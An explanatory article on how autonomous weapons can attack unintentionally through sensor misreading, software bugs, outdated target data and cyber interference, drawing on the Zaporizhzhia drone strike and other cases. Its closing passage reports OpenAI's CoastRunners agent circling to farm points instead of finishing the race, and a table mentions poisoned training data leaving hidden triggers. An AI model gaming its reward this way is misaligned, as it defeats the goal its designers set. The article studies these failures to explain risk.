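# How Misread Data, Algorithmic Failure and Cyberattack Can Cause Autonomous Weapons to Attack Unintentionally

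## What autonomous weapons are and what counts as an unintended attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, circles over an area for hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. Newer weapons use a camera and image-recognition software to search for vehicles, fuel tanks or people. Armed forces value autonomous weapons because they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. But they can also attack people or objects their users never meant to hit, with nobody in a position to notice beforehand. This can happen because the weapon misreads its sensor data, its software does the wrong thing, or an enemy deceives it or takes it over.

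### Who picks the target

Autonomous weapons, once activated, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, gave governments this definition in an August 2021 statement, which Rešlová reprints as part of a teaching case in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The weapon attacks when its sensors register something that fits a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target based on features such as shape, heat or radar signal. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

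The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same wording, defining an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. So a missile that homes in on a ship its operator picked is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its seeker, while a crude device that attacks anything of a given type is autonomous. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

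A weapon is not autonomous if a person chooses its target, even if it has no crew on board or no communications link. A person flies a remotely piloted drone over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable and decides what it hits. A missile flying to stored coordinates needs no contact with anyone, but a person chose the coordinates.

A drone with last-mile autonomy is closer to an autonomous weapon, but a person still picks the target. Software guides the drone through the final approach, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian drones recognise targets at about 1 km on average in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. A last-mile drone and an autonomous one can look identical from the outside, with the same airframe, camera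 and computer, and differ only in software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate kinds of system and warns that a criticism of one will not always hold for the other. That warning applies here because an autonomous drone, unlike a last-mile one, may attack a target that no person has looked at.

People in the field often describe the same differences by the operator's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack. Directive 3000.09 counts both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons as autonomous, since neither needs approval to fire.

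### From sensor to strike

An autonomous weapon goes through several steps between activation and impact. The first is sensing, in which a camera, heat sensor or radar receiver turns the scene into numbers. Detection software then marks part of this data as a probable object, and classification software compares the object with the target profile, usually scoring how well it fits. The weapon applies a rule to decide whether to fire, such as attacking if the score exceeds 0.9 and the object is inside a permitted area. For a drone that carries its own explosive, firing means committing to the final dive. Guidance steers the weapon or its munition until it hits.

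In a human-in-the-loop weapon, a person decides whether to fire after the system classifies a target. An autonomous weapon fires without that person, so no one can catch an error from an earlier step before the attack. Misread data, algorithmic failure and cyberattack can each cause errors at any step.

| Step | Misread data | Software failure | Hostile interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Fog, glare or dust hides part of the scene | A fault drops or delays sensor readings | Jamming drowns the signal, or a decoy imitates a target's heat |
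| Detection | Background clutter looks like an object | A bug merges two objects into one | An altered surface conceals an object or suggests a false one |
| Classification | A non-target fits the profile (a false positive) | An update loads the wrong profile | Tampered training data leaves a hidden trigger |
| Decision to fire | A wrong but confident score clears the threshold | A coding error permits an attack outside the set area | An intruder changes the threshold or sends a false command |
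| Guidance | The weapon mistakes one landmark for another | A steering error sends it into an obstacle | False satellite-navigation signals pull it off course |

The columns overlap. A decoy, for example, is an enemy's work, but it succeeds by making the weapon misread its data. The Department of Defense's definition of failure lists all the causes together, from human error and coding mistakes to cyberattack, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Sorting them is still useful because the remedies differ. More varied training images may prevent false positives, but they won't stop an intruder with a stolen password.

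### Unintended engagement, failure and misuse

The directive calls such an attack an unintended engagement, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property around a target, only when it exceeds what the law of war, the force's rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

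The test is what people intended, and the state of the machine does not enter into it. A drone whose motor dies over an empty field has failed without engaging anyone. Another drone may run exactly as its programmers wrote it and hit a school bus, because the bus fits a badly drawn profile for a troop carrier. That is an unintended engagement with no broken part anywhere. (The department's idea of failure is wide enough to include the bus as well, since it covers a system that does not perform "as intended or designed".)

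Some writers call such attacks "unintended aggression", meaning force that nobody intended. The phrase can mislead because "aggression" suggests a hostile motive, which the machine does not have.

Deliberate misuse is different from an unintended attack. If a commander sends a weapon against a hospital and it hits the hospital, the weapon has worked and the commander may have committed a crime. Misuse and malfunction can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because the damage looks the same and an attacker has a strong incentive to call a crime a malfunction. Real cases may also involve both.

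### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. In the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack from interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft that resembles a model aeroplane. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal.

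Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. On the way, its computer compared the camera view with stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near the station, the software was to select the exact point of impact by itself. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the software had been trained to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that this training was done in virtual reality.

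The drone never reached the tanks but hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the immediate cause was the drone's failure to manoeuvre around a building close to the station.

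Much of this was intended. People chose to launch, and they chose the petrol station and the category of object. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 also reports that the recovered software had been trained to recognise civilian targets. If the officials are right, the attack on the petrol station was misuse from the start rather than a sensor error.

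The drone's guidance failed, and it hit the wall on the way to its target. On the evidence so far, it did not mistake the building or the people beside it for propane tanks. Whether a poor match with the terrain images, a steering fault or the limits of a cheap airframe caused the collision is unclear. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states that "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." That is true, but it understates the operators' responsibility, because exploding propane tanks at a petrol station in a city could easily have killed bystanders too. The deaths of these three people were unintended in the narrow sense that nobody aimed at them or at that wall, but civilian deaths were foreseeable.

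Autonomy also played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. A drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall, though a pilot with a working video link might have seen the building, or the people, and turned away.

The strongest evidence that no one was flying the drones was their software. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the module had no encryption, so specialists could read both the terrain images and the code that set out what the drone was to recognise and attack. The hardware alone proves little. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, but a drone on a fixed course needs no antenna either, and a last-mile drone can carry the same computer.

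All of this evidence comes from one side in a war, though it has some outside support. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by an independent Russian outlet, notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The case for autonomy is therefore strong for this type of drone but a little weaker for the one used in this attack.

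Whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon is also open to argument. It fits the ICRC wording fairly easily, because its users did not choose the specific object it would hit. It is probably autonomous under the US directive as well, because its operators picked a place and a class of object, and the directive expressly refuses to treat a class as a specific target group. But someone could argue that the tanks at one named petrol station are a specific group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The classification can therefore depend heavily on how narrowly an operator draws the area.

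### Earlier reports of autonomous killing

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers earlier. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test in which ten quadcopters, switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their communications and attacked whatever they found in a selected area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the toll was judged to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

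The claim is plausible, but it rests on the word of one man who builds drones. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a human. Even if every detail is right, the attack was not unintended, because the users wanted to kill whoever was there, though they gave up any check on who that might be.

The Libyan case needs more caution. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar with remotely operated armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone or attacked in autonomous mode. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international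 law, makes the same point in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack autonomously.

Some later accounts of the Libya episode claim more than the panel reported. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* at least kept the "may". A news article that Rešlová reprints states that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but the panel used those words about Pantsir S-1 anti-aircraft missile systems. Other versions add a malfunction and civilian deaths. The panel's account of these drones mentions neither, so the episode is not evidence of an unintended attack.

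### How far such weapons are in use

In 2021 the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The use in Zaporizhzhia departs from nearly all of those limits, but it does not yet show that such use is common. As of late 2026, the technology both sides routinely use in Ukraine is last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry told reporters in September that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year and that a human still makes the decision, according to Hindustan Times.

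Full autonomy against ground targets looks experimental by comparison. Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested it in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and they had found similar wreckage before the fatal strike. Meduza reports that Ukraine has run its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea, with no known deaths. Ukrainian intelligence has also found Jetson modules in other Russian weapons, including a version of the long-range Shahed drone and the S-71M cruise missile. Whether these weapons choose their own targets depends on their software, which investigators can read only when they recover it intact and unencrypted.

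## How a weapon can misread its sensor data

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong object even when every part works and no enemy interferes. Its software has to infer what is in front of the sensor from an imperfect picture or radar echo, and some of those inferences will be wrong. How often they lead to a mistaken attack depends partly on the quality of the software and the number of civilian objects nearby.

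### How a score becomes a decision to fire

A digital camera image is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A radar image is also a grid, but each number records how strongly a patch of ground reflected the signal. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition by imaging radar, distinguishes detection from classification. Neural networks now commonly handle both stages. Engineers train a network on many labelled examples, adjusting its internal settings until its outputs mostly match the labels. For each possible target in a new image, the network then produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the object fits a category such as "tank".

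The weapon then compares the score with a threshold that people set in advance. Suppose a drone passes over four vehicles. A tank in the open scores 0.97, a tractor 0.81, a tank half hidden under trees 0.74 and a family car 0.12. With a threshold of 0.9, the drone treats only the tank in the open as a target. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds the hidden tank but also the tractor. No threshold includes both tanks and excludes the tractor, because the tractor scored higher than the hidden tank.

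Engineers describe this tradeoff with two rates. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that clear the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that clear it. Lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, and usually raises both, so moving it only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Better software can reduce one kind without increasing the other, for instance by giving the tractor a lower score.

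The right threshold for classifying an object as a target depends on the harm each kind of error would do. If a drone is hunting tanks near a village, a false positive may kill a family, while a missed tank is only a lost opportunity, which is a reason to set the threshold high. A missile-defence battery has reason to use a lower one, because a missed missile may kill the people the battery protects. But a lower threshold can also kill friendly aircrews, as happened in 2003 when US Patriot batteries classified their aircraft as enemy missiles.

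### Why most alarms can be false

If real targets are rare, most of the objects a detector flags can be civilian even when its false-positive rate is low. In a hypothetical example, a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. Its detector flags 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. On average, it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military objects and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 civilian ones, so only about 32% of the flagged objects are military. If the drone meets the objects in random order and dives onto the first one it flags, the odds are about two to one that it hits something civilian.

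Now suppose that dust and poor light cut the detection rate to 80% and raise the false-positive rate to 5%. The drone flags 8 military objects and 49.5 civilian ones, so the share of flagged objects that are military falls to about 14%. Almost all of that drop comes from the extra false positives, because the share would still be 29% if only the detection rate had fallen.

The general formula is:

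share of alarms that are real = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are military. Engineers call the result precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were military, about 98% of those the original detector (95% and 2%) identified as military would be. The same weapon could therefore be very reliable against an armoured column in a desert but wrong two times out of three in a town. A trial in which half the objects are military vehicles gives little idea of how the weapon would perform in the town.

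Users have some control over the base rate. They can draw the search area tightly around a known enemy position, which leaves out most civilian objects. In this example, that would protect civilians more than any likely improvement in the software. But it requires knowing where the enemy is, and armed forces often want autonomous weapons to search areas where they lack that information.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

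The calculation above treats the detector's error rates as fixed, but they depend on where and when people use it. A network's error rates on familiar images hold only for similar images, and a battlefield produces many that are different. Engineers call the difference distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. If x stands for the sensor data and y for the true category, they are roughly as follows:

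- In a covariate shift, the data x look different but mean the same thing. Smoke, snow or a new camera would do this, as would a tank with a home-made cage of armour on top.
- In a label shift, the mix of categories y changes, while each category looks as it did before. Moving from the desert to the town is a label shift.
- In a concept shift, the same data come to mean something else. Soldiers start driving civilian pickups, or a farmer buys an old army truck.

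Damaged equipment can pose several of these problems at once. A burnt-out tank keeps much of its outline, so it may still fit the target profile even though it is no longer a threat, and the people around it may be medics or scavengers.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which warned that "there will always be more variability in the real-world data of the battlefield" than in the data that engineers use to build and check a system. The article also describes an October 2020 presentation in which a military sensor company's executive boasted that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, while the video showed a person walking in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets.

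Three studies measured the effect in 2026. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) trained a network to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from ATRNet-STAR, a large dataset. The network was trained on images of two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on images of a factory, a city and woodland. A separate experiment changed the angle at which the radar looked down on the vehicles. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on infrared drone footage from three datasets and tested it on two others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added artificial fog to Anti-UAV300, a set of videos of drones filmed from the ground.

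The infrared and fog studies use mean average precision (mAP), which combines results across many thresholds. A detector scores higher when it finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and outlines objects more accurately. The table shows mAP on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shaya: naming vehicles by radar, new scenes | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct |
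| Shaya: naming vehicles by radar, new viewing angle | 83–89% correct | 57% at 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30°, 26% at 45° |
| Eker and colleagues: finding vehicles in infrared | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 on similar footage, 25.6 on footage from much lower altitude |
| Levy Birkental and colleagues: finding drones in fog | 56.7 mAP | 37.3 in the lightest fog, 2.2 in the heaviest |

None of these experiments tested a weapon. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is also harder than telling a tank from a car, so the fall from 96.8% to 22.8% probably overstates the drop to expect from a weapon with a simple target profile. Still, Podar and Colijn (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even rigorously tested systems may behave harmfully in real conditions, and these results make that plausible.

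Shaya also found part of the reason for the drop in accuracy in new scenes. With the vehicle blanked out and only the surrounding ground left, the network still identified the right vehicle 75.6% of the time in the training scenes. It had learned to recognise the ground, which happened to differ from one vehicle type to another. In the new scenes the ground misled the network, and blanking out the background instead of the vehicle raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. The same flaw appears in MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for over 25 years. Networks now score about 99% on it, but Shaya's network still scored 73.3% with the vehicle blanked out, where guessing would give 10%.

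Fog, by contrast, mostly makes a detector miss things. By the third of ten fog levels, the share of drones the detector found had dropped from 92% to 38%. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) likewise found that recall (the share of drones detected) fell much more sharply than precision (the share of detections that were correct). Both studies used artificial fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues made theirs thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were, so real fog of similar density may impair detection less.

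A weapon that fails to detect its target in fog usually hurts nobody. But its users may then lower the detection threshold, which produces more false positives. Missed detections are also dangerous if the weapon relies on its detector to hold fire when civilians are close to the target, because it may kill a civilian it failed to detect.

More varied training data helps. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the two new settings, the scores rose from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. An army may not have such images at the start of a war, so they also tested artificial ones made from ordinary colour photographs. The best mixtures gave about 60 to 70% of the improvement that real images did. This method is limited because a colour photograph does not record how warm an engine is. For fog, Levy Birkental and colleagues trained on a set of images, half of them foggy. This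 raised the score in moderate fog from 8.8 to 40.8, but in the thickest fog the score reached only 9.3.

Larger or more specialised models are a less reliable remedy. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, found that the ranking of detectors changed on unfamiliar terrain and that larger models did not consistently perform better there. Shaya tested a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more than the ordinary network and got only 16.8% right in new scenes. Suitable military data may also be scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) notes that KIIT-MiTA, a set of drone images of military objects, does not cover the variety of real conditions.

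### Why a high score can mislead

How cautious a threshold of 0.9 is depends on how well the scores are calibrated, that is, how closely they match how often the software is right. With calibrated scores, nine in ten of the objects scoring 0.9 really are targets. But neural networks often give high scores to things unlike anything in their training data, partly because engineers design many classifiers so that the scores for all the known categories must add up to 1. When such a classifier sees an unfamiliar vehicle, it has to divide the whole score among the categories it knows, and one of them may come out high.

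Shaya tested a similar case, in which the training data included images from the test angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types but not for the other ten. When the nearest training angle for those ten was 45° away, the network named them correctly only 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 better-covered types. Accuracy on the ten would have been 22.4% if no type had had training images from the test angle. Shaya calls these errors "confident" misidentifications, but counted only the top-scoring name and did not report the scores. The network also had no "unknown" category. Even so, this kind of error is worrying in a weapon, because it labels a vehicle outside the library as one inside it.

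Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the mix of objects differs from the one in the test set. Suppose engineers calibrated the score on a test set in which half the objects were military, so a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that an object is military. In the area from the earlier example, one object in 100 is military, so the odds before considering the sensor data are 1 to 99. The same evidence multiplies those odds by nine, which gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new mix of objects, but in a war they often have to guess it.

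It would help if a system could at least report a drop in its performance. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examined methods that estimate a radar detector's performance from its outputs, without knowing the correct answers. Some common methods tended to overestimate performance when the data differed from the training data. The paper proposes better methods that compare the outputs with an independent reference, but these still estimate only the detector's overall performance and cannot determine whether a particular object is a bus.

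### Target data that is out of date

A weapon also depends on data stored before launch, such as maps, target lists and terrain images. The drone that hit the apartment block in Zaporizhzhia used stored terrain images to stay on course. If the data is out of date, a weapon can find exactly what the data describes and still kill people its users never meant to harm.

The worst recent case of outdated target data involved ordinary missiles. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. People approved the target, the missiles flew to it, and nobody has reported that an autonomous weapon was involved. In September a UN fact-finding mission found that US forces had failed to update their targeting intelligence or confirm that the building was still a military objective,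 according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The mission called this more than simple negligence.

US officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave a similar account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the target list still classified it as part of the compound. Satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff had expected Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting software, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence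 of a software fault. As of October, the Pentagon had not released its report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN investigation in which three sources said targeting databases had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the sources considered the rush to build target lists a direct cause of the school strike.

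A better sensor on the missile would have helped only if the missile could also have recognised a school and called off the attack. An autonomous weapon is likewise vulnerable to errors in the search area, map of protected sites or library of target profiles that people supply. Computers could catch some of these errors before launch. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. NDTV reports that targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps. Checking a map that marked the school might well have alerted people to the error in Minab, though public maps also go out of date.

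### What sensors do not show

Even with perfect images and current data, a weapon would lack some of the facts needed to judge whether an attack is acceptable. Sensors measure physical quantities such as reflected light, heat and radar echoes, which often do not show whether someone is a civilian or has given up fighting.

Surrender is the easiest of these to recognise, because people who surrender usually try to make it obvious. Software could learn to recognise raised arms or a white flag in a clear picture. From a kilometre away, however, a person may be only a few pixels tall, and a heat camera may not register a white cloth. People also surrender in ways that have no standard appearance, such as climbing out of a vehicle and walking away. This would not affect the behaviour of a weapon whose profile describes only the vehicle.

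A wounded soldier lying in a field is still warm and has the outline of a person, so to a weapon's sensors they may look much like an unhurt soldier lying down to shoot. The difference matters because the law of war protects people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Civilian status and intent depend on what people are doing and why. A man carrying a rifle might be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep. Someone digging beside a road at night could be burying a mine or repairing a water pipe. Longer observation and knowledge of local habits can help distinguish these cases, but a target profile based on shape and heat includes neither.

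Human observers also misidentify targets. The Los Angeles Times describes a US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians in August 2021 after a misidentification. It is therefore unclear whether a person would always do better than software. But a person can notice something that isn't in the profile, such as a child's bicycle beside a truck, and hold off.

Restricting weapons to objects such as radars or unmanned drones avoids many of these problems, since a radar cannot surrender, but other recognition errors remain possible. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UN institute's report, told Popular Science that incomplete data could still lead a weapon meant to attack only machines to target people.

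### What better sensing can repair

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor, works well against errors that affect only one of them. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that registers heat from a cluster of radiators as people. An ordinary camera would probably correct that mistake, because radiators do not look like people in visible light.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. In an illustrative version of the 1,000-object example, the drone has two sensors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate, and attacks only if both flag an object. If their errors are independent, both sensors flag about 9.0 military objects and 0.4 civilian ones, so 96% of the alarms are real. But if half of each sensor's false positives are the same objects, such as buses that have both the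 shape and the engine heat of a troop carrier, both sensors flag about 10 civilian objects, and only 47% of the alarms are real.

Bad weather can make several sensors fail at once. Levy Birkental and colleagues recount that fog and light rain reportedly weakened both the visual and the thermal cameras when drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. Radar works through fog and darkness, but Shaya's results show that it has its own problems recognising vehicles. Fusion also cannot correct bad data that all the sources share. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggests that AI could compare target data from several platforms to check that the data are accurate. If all the platforms drew on the same old record, their data would match and still be wrong.

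Recalibrating the scores can fix a different problem, in which changed conditions move all the scores up or down together. If fog lowers every score by 0.2, lowering the threshold by 0.2 restores the old balance between misses and false positives. Changing the threshold doesn't help when the software can no longer tell the two kinds of object apart. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a study of software that spots anomalies in images, distinguishes these two causes of lost performance. For one method in the study, shifting scores caused 23.3 of the 34.1 points lost. For another, 22.7 of the 29.6 points were lost because the software could no longer tell the objects apart.

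A weapon can also hold fire when the uncertainty is too high. This suits an attacking drone better than a self-driving car or a missile-defence battery, because a drone that does nothing loses only a target. Shaya suggests a simple check that doesn't require a better network. The system would calculate the difference between the current viewing angle and that of the nearest reference image for each possible vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst if the difference is large. A weapon with no link to an analyst could hold fire instead.

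Abstaining depends on uncertainty estimates, which also get worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied software that labels images pixel by pixel and defers the uncertain cases. Deferral cut errors by 45.6% on clean images, but by only 7.9% after mild noise and blurring and by 25.0% after severe degradation. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) adds that it is often unrealistic to expect a single threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. A cautious threshold will therefore make the weapon pass up many real targets, and its users may be tempted to relax the setting.

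Abstaining also does not help when the sensor data are clear but the target profile is wrong. An old army truck driven by a civilian in good light may get a high and stable score from every sensor on the weapon. The software would then measure no uncertainty that could trigger it to hold fire.

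## How software faults and badly set goals can cause an attack

When a weapon attacks an old army truck because the truck fits a badly drawn profile, the fault is in the weapon's instructions rather than its sensing, and better sensors would not fix it. The same is true when a programmer writes a rule incorrectly, when two pieces of software that work on their own conflict with each other, or when a rule works exactly as written but leaves out something its author took for granted.

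### Coding errors

A coding error, or bug, makes a program do something other than what its programmer meant. Suppose a drone is meant to attack only objects that score above 0.9 and are inside the permitted area. If the programmer types "or" instead of "and", the drone will attack anything inside the area, plus any high-scoring object outside it. Testers would probably catch this bug quickly, because the drone would misbehave on almost every flight.

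Bugs that appear only in rare conditions are more likely to survive testing. Suppose the drone must hold fire if the nearest school is less than 200 m away. If satellite navigation drops out, the program cannot calculate the distance and may store a value called "not a number" instead. Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, the comparison "less than 200" is false for that value, so the rule does not stop the attack. If the programmer had instead allowed an attack only when the distance is at least 200 m, that comparison would also be false, and the drone would hold fire. The two versions behave identically on every flight with working navigation, so those flights would not reveal the bug.

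A bug of this rare kind disabled a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and its software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. After the system had run continuously for 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second, long enough for a Scud missile to travel more than half a kilometre. The battery therefore searched for an incoming Scud in the wrong place and never fired. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks, and corrected software arrived the next day.

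A timing error kept the Patriot from attacking, but such an error could also cause an unintended attack. For example, a weapon might calculate a moving target's position from an old sighting and fire at the wrong spot.

### Interactions that nobody tested

Two programs can each work as designed and still fail when combined. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave thruster data in imperial units and another team's software was written for metric units. In a weapon, the same kind of mismatch could make software treat a height in feet as one in metres.

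Software can also fail when its surroundings change. In February 2007 a group of US F-22 fighters flew from Hawaii towards Japan. When they crossed the 180th meridian, which the international date line roughly follows, several of their computer systems crashed. The pilots lost navigation and some communications, and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Engineers had a fix within about two days. Nobody had altered the aircraft before the flight, but they had crossed a line where longitude jumps from 180° west to 180° east.

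The F-22s did not attack anything, and they had pilots to turn them round. But the same jump in longitude could cause a drone to release a weapon in the wrong place. Suppose a drone may attack only in a strip of sea between 179.5° east and 179.5° west, which computers usually store as 179.5 and −179.5. The software sorts the two borders into a smaller and a larger number, then checks whether the drone's longitude lies between them. This check would work correctly in Nevada, but for this strip it would allow the drone to attack everywhere except inside the intended area, because almost every longitude on Earth lies between −179.5 and 179.5.

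### Goals that leave something out

Commanders leave much unsaid when they give orders to people. An officer who tells a crew to destroy fuel trucks in a valley does not need to add that they should spare one parked beside a clinic if another stands alone 300 m further on. Software lacks the background knowledge to infer this, so if its rule is to attack the nearest truck, it attacks the one beside the clinic.

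Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this weakness brittleness. Scharre (2016) explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous system does exactly what its program specifies, which makes it reliable or maddening depending on whether the program suits the situation. An everyday example is an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m.

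The missing item can also be something that changes after launch. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), has a chart of possible causes of failure, one of which is a change in the context for lethal force while the weapon is already on its way. For example, a ceasefire might begin while a drone is circling over an area for hours. If nobody gave the drone an expiry time or a way to receive a recall, it will go on attacking targets that were legitimate before the ceasefire.

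Designers can add rules, such as a minimum distance from clinics, to cover the omissions they think of. But each new rule has its own gaps, and designers are most likely to overlook what seems too obvious to write down.

### Goals that software learns

Some software learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program acts in a simulator, receives points for results its designers chose to reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns the most points. It may find a way to earn points that the designers never wanted.

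In 2016, OpenAI published a well-known example of a badly set goal. It had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, ramming other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

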